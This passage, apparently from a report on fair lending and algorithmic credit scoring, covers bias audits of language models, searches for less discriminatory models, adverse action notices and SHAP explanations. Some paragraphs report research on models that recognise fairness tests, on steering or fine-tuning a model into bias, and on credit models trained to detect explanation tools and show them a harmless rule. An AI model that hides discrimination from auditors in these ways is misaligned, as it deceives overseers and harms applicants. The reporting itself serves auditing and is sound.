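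To close this kind of gap, the lender would have to change its pricing model or limit its loan officers' discretion. Improving the credit score would not close it, because the lender adds the gap after the score is calculated. The European Commission's draft guidelines would leave a separate pricing model outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a provider could pass every check on its scoring model while the gap remained.

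### Outcomes known only for people approved in the past

A lender trains its model on the applicants it approved in the past. Suppose loan officers approved applicants from group A on their files alone, but required those from group B to also have a good employer reference, which the bank did not record. Group B's borrowers would then repay better than other people in B with similar files. The model would overestimate how likely group B applicants are to repay, and the bank would approve some who could not. If the officers had instead relied on unrecorded references for group A, the model would overestimate repayment in A. A tester therefore cannot assume that missing outcomes for refused applicants always hurt the group that lenders used to refuse.

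The best check is to find out what happened to the people the lender turned away. More than 90% of the applicants in Blattner and Nelson's mortgage data had some other loan on their credit report, and about half had a car loan. The researchers counted an applicant as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. They also used the increase in lending by US banks just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities. Banks then approve some people they would normally refuse, and the repayment of those loans shows how risky such applicants are.

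Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on applicants' other loans, including those of people whose mortgage applications had failed. The models were still less accurate for minority applicants, so missing outcomes are unlikely to be the main reason for noisy scores. But people whom lenders have always refused have few other loans to observe, and those refusals are one reason their credit files are thin. A different algorithm cannot supply the missing outcomes, so the lender has to get them from a credit bureau or by lending to some people below the cut-off.

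### Language models as loan assessors

A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions such as whether to approve a loan. None of the banks in the ECB's workshops used one for scoring, but lenders may use them to read documents or advise staff. Researchers test these models by submitting the same application twice and changing only a cue to the applicant's race, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the cue.

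For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, combining three credit scores with two races. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 versions and at what interest rate. In further experiments they replaced the stated race with a name or a city.

| Cue in the application | Fewer approvals for Black applicants | Higher interest rate |
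|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 percentage points | 0.35 points |
| Name that most people associate with Black or white Americans | 1.3 percentage points | 0.10 points |
| City with the state's highest or lowest share of Black residents | 0.3 percentage points, not significant | 0.06 points |

Being labelled Black reduced an applicant's chance of approval as much as having a credit score 120 points lower. The gaps were larger for applicants with weak credit. All eight leading models that Bowen and colleagues tested in 2024 recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, although the Llama models approved nearly everyone. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed its approval gap and reduced its interest rate gap by about 60%.

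*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five models that anyone can download and found racial gaps larger than those in historical lending. The simplest prompt gave the model little more than a race and a credit score, which no lender would do. One model recommended higher rates for Black applicants with low scores but was also more confident about approving them.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues ran up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications through seven newer models, looking for effects that the models did not mention in their written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B approved applicants from minority groups 2 to 6 percentage points more often, and five models favoured women by about 2 points. A lender that relied on such a model could still be treating people differently because of race or sex, with men or non-minority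 applicants at a disadvantage.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They changed only the names on the files and asked each model to rate, approve or rank the applicants. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was significant after they corrected for multiple testing. For lending, they could rule out a bias in ratings as large as one reported in earlier work on charitable aid, but not a bias of that size in rankings. They used only 12 credit files. The models usually recognised obvious fairness tests as such, so they may behave differently with real applicants.

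Part of the change may come from the audits' statistics. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) proved in *AgentFairBench* that one common check for random variation makes six groups appear to differ by about 2.25 times the noise even when there is no real gap. The check compares the widest difference among six averages with the difference between only two runs, and chance alone tends to spread six values further apart than two.

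Older and smaller models still show large gaps. In November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues reported tests of four open models, three from 2024 and one adapted for finance from a 2024 model. They took 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused and showed each model two versions of each, one with the details of the applicant's mostly minority neighbourhood and one with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same city area with a similar income. Three of the four models refused the minority version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the minority versions and 34.0% of the white ones. Unlike in Bowen's tests, instructions against bias did not reliably reduce the gap and sometimes widened it. The prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which a careful lender would leave out.

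These results still matter because a bank that wants to keep customer data in-house may well choose a small open model, and might retrain it on its own loans. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two Bank of England researchers, reports a test of Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of synthetic US mortgage applications with Black-associated and white-associated names. The model approved both groups equally, but its internal calculations still distinguished between them. By amplifying that difference inside the model, the researchers could reverse almost all of its decisions. They could also make it consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 new parameters. A bank that adapts a model should therefore repeat the audit afterwards, even if the original passed.

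Bias can also arise in clerical tasks such as checking bank statements. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on statements like those mortgage lenders check for money from abroad. Seven models classified transfers from people with English names as foreign 15.7% of the time, and transfers from people with names from other languages far more often. A lender that asks extra questions about every flagged transfer would delay or lose more applicants from those language groups, even if its credit score treated everyone alike.

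### Algorithms compared with loan officers

The best evidence that algorithms narrow gaps concerns approvals. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, Bartlett and his co-authors found that face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that these estimates did not account for credit scores. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority applicants had less access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same loan officer. It also reports that automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

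Bhutta and colleagues found that the unexplained gap fell from about 8 points to 2 as automated underwriting spread, which also fits the view that automation helps. But they attribute the drop to lenders' better compliance with fair lending law, and they found no clear sign that the gap was smaller at online lenders. Other changes over those 25 years could also have contributed.

The evidence on prices is less favourable to algorithms. The 2019 working paper found that the racial gap in interest rates was 40% smaller at online lenders than at other lenders. The 2022 version found that the gap was similar at both for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller at online lenders only for some government-insured loans. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending*, which covers 2018 to 2023, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers consistently got less favourable terms than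 white borrowers. It compared large and small banks, credit unions, online lenders and other non-bank lenders.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the algorithm replaces. Replacing a loan officer with an algorithm removes that person's discretion, but Fuster and colleagues compared a simple algorithm with a more complex one, so there was no discretion to remove. A more precise model may also narrow the gap in approvals while widening the gap in prices, because it lets a lender accept risky applicants it would once have refused, but at high rates.

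The deeper disagreement is over whether a credit score is a fair basis for comparison. Bhutta and colleagues count the 40-point difference in scores as an explanation for refusals, while Blattner and Nelson show that the scores themselves are less accurate for minority applicants. Both findings can be true, because a lender may treat everyone with the same file alike even though the files describe some people less accurately than others. Under the CFPB's reading of ECOA, the first finding largely settles whether the lender discriminated, since it did not treat anyone differently because of race. Under the Fair Housing Act, the Equality Act or EU equality law, the lender may still have to justify relying on the score.

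## Justifying a gap and searching for a fairer model

A lender may keep a model that produces a gap in approvals between groups if it has a legally acceptable reason for using it. That reason is nearly always that the model predicts who will default. This justification is weaker if another model would predict about as well with a smaller gap. Courts have said little about how close the two models' accuracy has to be.

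### When accuracy is a good enough reason

Under the effects tests that still govern mortgages and, in some states, other loans, a lender can usually establish business need by showing that its model is accurate. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, note wide agreement that a lender may rely on an empirical prediction of creditworthiness. An applicant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Lending cases rarely reach that stage, because regulators' cases tend to settle first.

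Regulators have supplied most of the guidance on how good an alternative must be, and it is inconsistent. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) recounts that HUD refused to require an "equally effective" alternative because many housing practices are hard to quantify. Joint procedures for bank examiners have used "equally effective" in one place and "approximately equally effective" in another. HUD wrote in 2020 that a business need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that an alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more.

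The CFPB went furthest in its cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which let car dealers add to customers' interest rates. It named three alternative policies, each of which would have reduced the lenders' revenue. Both cases settled, so no judge decided whether the law required the lenders to give up that revenue.

In Britain, the lender has to prove that its rule is proportionate. Good predictions show that a model suits the aim of avoiding bad loans, but not that it is reasonably necessary if another model would avoid almost as many with half the gap. The lender could reply that the other model costs more, but under *Heskett* it also needs another reason, such as the harm that extra defaults do to borrowers.

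EU law adds a proportionality step that the American test lacks. In *CHEZ*, the Bulgarian case about electricity meters, the Court of Justice accepted that preventing tampering was a legitimate aim. It told the Bulgarian court to check whether milder measures would work and, if none would, whether the harm to residents was still out of proportion to the aim. A bank could therefore lose a discrimination case even if nobody can build an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

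| Law | Does accuracy justify an unintended gap? | Who has to deal with alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, as the CFPB reads it | The lender needs no justification | Nobody |
| Fair Housing Act and state effects tests | Yes, unless a less discriminatory alternative exists | Usually the applicant |
| Equality Act, section 19 | Not alone; the model must be reasonably necessary | The lender |
| EU race and sex directives | Not alone; the model must be necessary and the harm proportionate | The lender |

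### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Many models can predict default equally well and still disagree about individual people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose two models each misjudge 3,700 of 10,000 applicants. One tends to underrate people with short credit files, and the other people with irregular incomes. If short files are more common in group B, the first model will refuse more of that group. Ordinary training only reduces the total error, so it gives a developer no reason to prefer either model.

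The model a developer ends up with can depend on small choices, such as which past loans go into the training sample, which variables are kept, or which random number starts the process. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look.

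*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows mathematically that if two groups repay at different rates, a perfect model has to approve them at different rates. Suppose the invented lender earns £300 on each repaid loan and loses £3,000 on each default. With perfect foresight, it would lend to the 7,200 good payers in group A and the 1,700 in group B, approving 90% of group A and 85% of group B, and earn £2.67 million. The cheapest way to equalise the approval rates would be to turn away 400 good payers in group A, at a cost of £120,000.

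Profit and equal approval rates therefore have to conflict only if a model earns more than £2.55 million. The lender's model earns £949,200, so the lender cannot argue that the gap is mathematically unavoidable. But the calculation does not prove that the lender could build a better model, because Laufer and colleagues allowed for any possible set of decisions, including ones that no lender could make from real data.

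### Changing the variables, the data or the training goal

The oldest search method is to remove one variable, retrain the model, and check whether the gap narrows by more than accuracy falls. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model*, and most of those who described a search said their company used this "drop-one" method. It works fairly well on a scorecard with a dozen variables. In a boosted model with hundreds, other variables can substitute for the removed one, so the gap may barely change. One engineer they interviewed said the method "doesn't work anymore".

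A lender can also test combinations of variables, but 20 variables already allow more than a million of them. Sometimes replacing a variable works better than dropping it. For example, gross income understates what many older applicants can afford, because they pay less tax on it. A lender can correct this by adjusting for untaxed income, and still use income in the model.

Reweighting keeps all the variables and changes how much each past loan counts in training. The usual formula is:

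weight = (group's share of borrowers × outcome's share of borrowers) / share of borrowers with both

Suppose the training data resemble the invented lender's applicants. Group B makes up 20% of them, and 89% of all applicants would repay. If group and repayment were unrelated, good payers from B would make up 17.8% of the total. They make up 17%, so each gets a weight of 1.05, while each defaulter from B gets a weight of 0.73. With these weights, both groups appear to repay at 89%, and belonging to B no longer predicts default by itself. However, the model will tend to overestimate repayment in B, where the true rate is 85%.

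Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared credit-scoring models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. Alcarva defined the disadvantaged group by a mixture of ethnicity and social position. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.734 and an approval ratio of 0.67. A neural network had a higher AUROC, 0.792, but a lower approval ratio, 0.58. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUROC by 0.011.

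A fairness penalty changes what the training tries to achieve. The developer adds the gap to the quantity that the training minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × gap

With λ at zero, the developer ignores the gap, and a higher λ narrows it but reduces accuracy more. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each borrower's group from the first model's scores, and the training penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. In Alcarva's tests this produced a ratio of 0.84 with an AUROC of 0.765, still better than ordinary logistic regression on both measures. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents the method as the company's way of looking for alternatives.

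In *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2022), Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann compared the profit that methods like these produced. They found that building fairness into the training gave a good balance between profit and fairness, and that a lender could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at fairly low cost. They recommended judging a scorecard by its errors among good payers and among defaulters in each group, not by approval rates alone.

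If a penalty fails to narrow the gap, the developer cannot tell whether no fairer model exists or the training missed it. Gillis and colleagues solved this for linear models, which include ordinary scorecards. Their software searches for the model with the smallest gap in wrongful refusals of good payers, without refusing a larger share of all good payers or approving a larger share of all defaulters than the current model does. If the search runs to the end, a lender can use the result to show that no linear model that meets these conditions has a smaller gap on that data.

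Researchers ran 18 searches for a fairer model on three public datasets. In the clearest result, from 10,459 credit records, the current model's wrongful refusal rate differed by 13.9 percentage points between people with thin files and everyone else. The search found a model that cut the difference to 3.3 points. The new model also refused fewer good payers overall (50.9%, down from 52.3%) and approved fewer defaulters (8.6%, down from 9.6%).

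These figures come from the same records the software used in its search, so they overstate the new model's improvement. On separate records, the improvement held in 15 of the 18 cases. Some results from the smallest dataset, which had about 200 people to search on, look implausibly good. One alternative model refused no good payers, while the current model refused 36% of them.

### Training many models and choosing one

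A lender can retrain a model many times using the same method with small random changes, then pick the version with the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues did this with up to 100 models at a time. They used a standard dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000 and measured the result on people the models had not seen.

| Type of model | Gap in selection rates | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 4.5 points smaller | No significant change |
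| Logistic regression | 1.7 points smaller | Worse |
| Random forest | 1.0 point smaller | Better |

On a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, where the gap was already small, they found no significant improvement. They also found that the more models a developer tries, the more likely it is to reject one that later turns out to be fairer than the one it chose. The existence of a fairer rejected model is therefore poor evidence of bad faith.

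Lenders object that the search for a fairer model has no natural end. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. The lender puts a monetary value on narrowing the gap, and stops when the expected improvement from another model is worth less than that model costs. For example, if a model costs £50 to train and check, and the lender values each percentage point off the gap at £5,000, it should stop when it expects the next model to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 percentage points. The method gives a statistical upper limit on that improvement, which the lender can show to a court.

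Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models on data about income, employment and mortgages. The spread between the largest and smallest gaps was often about 20%, while accuracy varied by less than 5% in almost every case. After about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. They estimated that computing for the whole experiment cost $165. But they trained on samples of 3,000 records, and a bank with a million records should expect its models to differ less.

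Retraining one type of model also covers only some of the possible alternatives. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different types of model as well.

If an applicant proposed an alternative model in court, the judge would have to ask how it would perform on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues point out that someone who already has the data can always build a model that looks perfect on it by memorising the answers. The judge would probably trust a simple model more than a complicated one.

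### A second model for the invented lender

Suppose the invented lender's search produces a second model.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 4,800 | 4,720 |
| Approved in group B | 850 | 980 |
| Approval ratio | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Good payers approved in A | 64% | 63% |
| Good payers approved in B | 48% | 55% |
| Defaults | 226 | 237 |
| Applicants judged correctly | 63.0% | 63.3% |
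| Profit | £949,200 | £927,900 |

The second model is slightly more accurate but earns 2.2% less, because one default costs as much as ten repaid loans earn. Whether it counts as a less discriminatory alternative depends on the test. It passes on simple accuracy but fails Gillis and colleagues' conditions, because it approves 21.5% of applicants who would default instead of 20.5%. It also fails the stricter definition in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group, because it makes more mistakes in group A.

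The second model costs the lender money because of its results in group A, not its extra lending to group B. In B, the lender makes 120 more loans that customers repay and 10 more that they do not, for a gain of £6,000. In A, it loses 81 good customers and has one more default, which costs £27,300. The lender cannot use the first model for A and the second for B, since that would treat applicants differently because of their group. It still has a reason to keep searching, because a single model that kept most of the gain in B and ranked applicants in A a little better than the second model does would earn more than the first.

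A British court would weigh the £21,300 against cutting the gap among good payers from 16 points to 8. The lender could point to the 11 extra defaults, but would struggle to show that the first model was reasonably necessary. The outcome of an American mortgage case might depend on which of HUD's statements the court followed.

### The Upstart dispute

The best-documented argument over accuracy concerns Upstart, whose credit model used data including applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published evidence that such data could disadvantage borrowers by race. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let an outside monitor, a team led by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, examine its model.

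The monitor found no variable that was a close proxy for race and no gap in prices, but it found lower approval rates for Black applicants. It then searched for alternatives by testing subsets of the model's variables and adjusting the training settings. To decide whether an alternative performed comparably, it looked at how much Upstart's own performance measure, which covers both default and early repayment, varied between tests. It set ranges of 10 points either side of the average for 68% confidence and 20 points for 95%.

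One alternative significantly narrowed the approval gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants and stayed within the 10-point range. Another narrowed them further but stayed only within the 20-point range. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably and offered its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate. The two sides ended the arrangement in March 2024 without agreement, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024). Relman Colfax (2024) still believed it had found an alternative that "would likely have been" viable. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations.

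The monitor's range is a lenient test. Chance alone would move the invented lender's profit by about £49,000 in either direction in a typical year, so the second model's £21,300 shortfall is well within the range. But the two models would lend to mostly the same people, so luck would affect both alike. A developer can therefore measure the difference between their profits more precisely than either profit alone. Even a small expected loss would also recur every year.

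Lenders' retraining practices also weaken Upstart's side of the argument. A vendor told Black and colleagues that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why a smaller loss should be unacceptable when the aim is to reduce a disparity. A lender that tolerates such declines would find it hard to argue in court that a 2.2% loss is too much.

The monitor took nearly two years to produce its alternatives, with Upstart's cooperation, and by then Upstart had changed its model. A refused applicant with no access to the model would have little chance of finding an alternative. Black and colleagues therefore argued in 2024 that lenders should have a legal duty to search for fairer alternatives before they use a model. Two of the researchers had advised the Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship. No court had considered such a duty when they wrote.

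### What lenders accept, and what the CFPB found in January 2025

Without a legal figure for acceptable performance loss, lenders have set their own. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three common tolerances. An alternative qualifies if it performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, falls within the current model's margin of error, or beats an earlier version that the lender used. Other lenders accept no loss. One interviewee complained to Black and colleagues that modellers treat a change of 0.000001 in AUROC as meaningful. At several institutions, the fair lending team only advises, and an executive can reject a fairer model as too expensive.

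In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the CFPB published findings from examinations of credit card lenders in a special edition of its *Supervisory Highlights*. Examiners reported that some lenders' scoring models, a few of which used more than a thousand variables, produced worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. Using freely available debiasing software, the examiners built alternative models that appeared to have smaller gaps and comparable accuracy, and they told the lenders to look for such models themselves. They did not say how close the accuracy had to be to count as comparable.

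The CFPB no longer gives its findings much weight. In a spring 2025 memo, it said it would not pursue bias cases based only on statistics, and its 2026 rule removed the effects test that had justified the examinations. The findings never bound lenders in general, but a state regulator or a plaintiff in a mortgage case could still cite them as evidence that an ordinary search for a fairer model can work.

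### Whether choosing a model by its racial gap is itself discrimination

Every search for a fairer model needs data on race or sex, or estimates of them, and some lawyers argue that using these data makes the result direct discrimination. The risk depends on how the data are used. Giving one race extra points is the obvious case. Reweighting and fairness penalties use borrowers' race during training, but the finished model never receives an applicant's race. Choosing between finished models uses race only to measure their results.

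Many American lenders avoid even the milder forms. At some companies, modellers are not allowed to see the results of the fairness tests, so the testing team tells them to change the model without saying what is wrong. One lender gives its modellers an automatic estimate of the gap but limits how often they can run it, because 150 runs could in effect reveal applicants' race. Other lenders are comfortable comparing finished models. An engineer whose team searched many alternatives told Black and colleagues that the team's lawyers approved the search because it used the data only to measure each result.

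*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) supports the objection. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had passed, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who did well. A member of group A whom the first model would have approved but the second refuses could make a similar complaint.

Supporters of the search can cite the same judgment, in which the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that it is fair to every race. A lender that compares models before using them is designing a test, and it takes nothing from applicants who have already passed one. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court added that awareness of race does not by itself invalidate an attempt to solve a problem with race-neutral tools.

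These replies are stronger for mortgages than for credit cards. In both cases the Court was discussing statutes that prohibit unintended effects, so a business had a legal reason to look for them. The CFPB says that ECOA gives lenders no such reason. Its ban on intentional proxies also covers those meant to help a group, so a lender that chose variables because they favour group B would be at risk. The lender would have a much better defence if it chose the model that refuses the fewest good payers, whatever their race.

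British and EU law leave more room to make a model fairer. A British lender has to consider less discriminatory alternatives to justify its model under section 19 of the Equality Act, so a court is unlikely to hold that adopting one is direct discrimination in itself. Section 158 also permits proportionate steps to overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act lets companies use ethnicity data to correct bias as well as to detect it, which would make little sense if every correction were illegal. Separate cut-offs by race would still be hard to defend in either place, and no court has yet decided which corrections to a credit model are lawful.

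### What a lender gains where no law requires a search

A credit card issuer in a US state without an effects test can now ignore an unintended gap. It may still gain from searching for a fairer model, because the search can reveal good customers whom the current model scores too low, as it did in Gillis and colleagues' tests on credit records. The invented lender would learn that it was turning away profitable customers in group B.

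Searching for a fairer model also helps protect a lender if a court restores the effects test. A lender that also makes mortgages, or lends in New York, needs the staff and records anyway. Computing is cheap, so most of the expense is modellers' and lawyers' time.

Searching for a fairer model leaves records that a plaintiff could use. Few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed thought lenders would search voluntarily. A lawyer at one lender said it would not even review its models without the legal risk, and that it worried more about examiners than about lawsuits. A vendor who also knew the insurance industry had seen no regular testing there, where regulators had not required it. Lenders whose only legal risk was under ECOA are therefore the most likely to stop searching.

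## Explaining a refusal and giving the applicant a human review

In the United States, a lender must give a refused applicant its specific reasons, but no federal law entitles her to have a person review the application. In the EU and the UK, she can often demand a human review, but she usually gets an explanation only if she asks for one.

### The American adverse action notice

Under Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice with either the reasons or a statement that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. Lenders must also send this notice when they close someone's account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. They don't have to send it if they offer a smaller or more expensive loan and the applicant accepts, so a borrower who gets a high rate because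 of a model may never receive reasons under Regulation B.

The lender must give the specific, main reasons for the refusal. It may not simply write that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or failed its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored and include every principal one. The lender must name a factor even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repayment (the commentary's example is the age of a car), but it does not have to explain why the factor counted against her. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

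If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second list. The lender must name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used, and list up to four key factors that lowered that score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The two lists can differ, because a bureau may lower an applicant's score for high card balances while the lender refuses her for low income. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) therefore warned lenders that the bureau's key factors do not count as reasons under Regulation B.

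Congress amended ECOA in 1976 to require lenders to explain refusals. It expected the requirement to discourage discrimination, and it wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes or improve their credit.

### What the CFPB wrote about algorithms, and whether it still stands

In May 2022 the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 (Federal Register, 2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. A footnote adds that software that explains a model after the fact only approximates it, and that the lender must be able to check those explanations, which may be impossible for some models.

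The 2023 circular covered how lenders word their reasons. Many lenders use the CFPB's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons, and some ticked the closest match. The CFPB told them to write in the real reason if it was not on the list. If a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped or what she bought, it would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" was too vague.

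That second example matters for the card issuer whose model marked down a mix of pharmacy, childcare and clothing purchases. A refused woman learns almost nothing from a letter that cites "purchasing history". If the letter named the purchases, she could suspect that the model penalises things women buy more often, and would have a reason to complain to a state regulator.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), contains no criticism of either circular's reasoning. The CFPB explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but does not appear to have reissued either document.

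The withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official commentary, and a court may still find a withdrawn circular persuasive (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB's April 2026 rule did not change the notice requirements either. Most of what the circulars required comes from the commentary, so a lender with a boosted model still has to give accurate and specific reasons. The CFPB's examples, such as the one about purchases, no longer have official backing. A lender that gives "purchasing history" as a reason today faces more risk from a private lawsuit or a state attorney general than from the CFPB.

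### How a lender turns a score into reasons

A lender that uses a scorecard can find the reasons for a refusal by subtracting the applicant's points on each variable from a reference applicant's. On the scorecard at the start, an applicant with one late payment and 95% of her available credit in use gets −14 and −27 points for those two variables. A reference applicant with no late payments and 20% in use gets 8 and 16. The first applicant scores 22 points lower on late payments and 43 lower on credit use, so her credit use is the main reason.

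A boosted model has no fixed points to subtract, so many developers use Shapley values instead. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players in a game, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 in a tool called SHAP. The players are the variables, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the reference applicant's:

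φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of the difference that goes to variable i, and n is the number of variables. The sum runs over every set S of the other variables, and v(S) is the score of an imaginary person who has the refused applicant's values for the variables in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest.

Suppose a model has three variables and a cut-off of 600. The reference applicant uses 20% of her card limits, has no late payments and has an eight-year-old credit file. The refused applicant uses 85%, has one late payment and has a one-year-old file.

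| Values taken from the refused applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 660 |
| Card use | 620 |
| Late payment | 640 |
| File length | 635 |
| Card use and late payment | 580 |
| Card use and file length | 595 |
| Late payment and file length | 615 |
| All three (the refused applicant) | 555 |

The model deducts more points for heavy card use if the applicant has also paid late. To divide the 105-point difference among the three variables, the lender changes the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's, one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. Changing card use lowers the score by 40 points in the three orders where it comes before the late payment and by 60 in the three where it comes after, an average of 50. The same calculation gives 30 points for the late payment and 25 for the file length, and the three shares add up to 105. The letter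 would list high card use first, then the late payment, then the short credit history.

With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ combinations to score, so the software samples some of them or uses shortcuts that exploit the structure of decision trees.

### Why correct arithmetic can produce poor reasons

The reasons a lender gives for a refusal depend on the reference applicant it uses for comparison. The commentary to Regulation B allows a lender to compare the refused applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, and it accepts other methods that produce similar results. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who passed with 620 and has an eight-year-old file, no late payment and the same heavy card use. The difference is now 65 points, with 40 from the late payment, 25 from the file length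 and none from card use. The letter would therefore list the late payment first and leave out card use.

The second letter would be much less useful to the applicant. If she cut her card use to 20%, she would score 615 and get the loan. If she had never paid late, she would score only 595, and with an eight-year-old file she would score 580. The second letter lists two things that only time can change and leaves out the one change that would be enough by itself. It may still comply with Regulation B, which requires a lender to explain its decision but not to advise the applicant.

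Some lenders may want to tell applicants what would have changed the result. This is difficult because changing one thing in real life often changes others, as Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020. For example, an applicant who pays off her credit cards by emptying her savings account may lose points for low savings. For some people, no realistic change is enough to get approved. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu showed in 2019 how a lender can check whether a linear credit model would leave applicants in that position before using it.

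Correlated variables also distort the reasons. Suppose the developer replaces card use with two similar measures, this month's use and the six-month average. If the model relies on them equally, each gets 25 of card use's 50 points. The late payment, with 30, becomes the first reason, although the applicant's behaviour and score are the same. A lender can avoid this by adding up the points for related variables before ranking them, but someone has to decide which variables belong together.

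Mixing values from two people can also create applicants who could not exist, such as someone with eight years of on-time payments on a one-year-old file. The training data contains nobody like this, so the model's score is little better than a guess. Some researchers instead fill in the missing values from real people who resemble the applicant. That method can give a share of the difference to a variable the model never uses, because it is correlated with one the model does use. A lender that followed it could list a factor it had not scored, which Regulation B forbids.

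In 2022, researchers from Stanford and the non-profit FinRegLab tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. Some reliably identified the variables that drove a decision, but none did best on every test. In the same year, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which variables mattered most, including on data about German borrowers.

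An explanation can also be deliberately misleading. Explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP test a model on many artificial applicants. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues trained discriminatory models, including a credit model that decided by sex, to recognise these applicants. The models discriminated against real people but applied a harmless rule to the artificial ones, and the tools often reported the harmless rule. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Few lenders would do this, but a regulator shouldn't accept the output of such a tool as proof that a model ignores sex.

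A lender can check the reasons in its refusal letter by rescoring the applicant with the listed factors improved. If the score barely rises, those reasons are wrong.

### When a credit score is itself an automated decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least give the person the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision.

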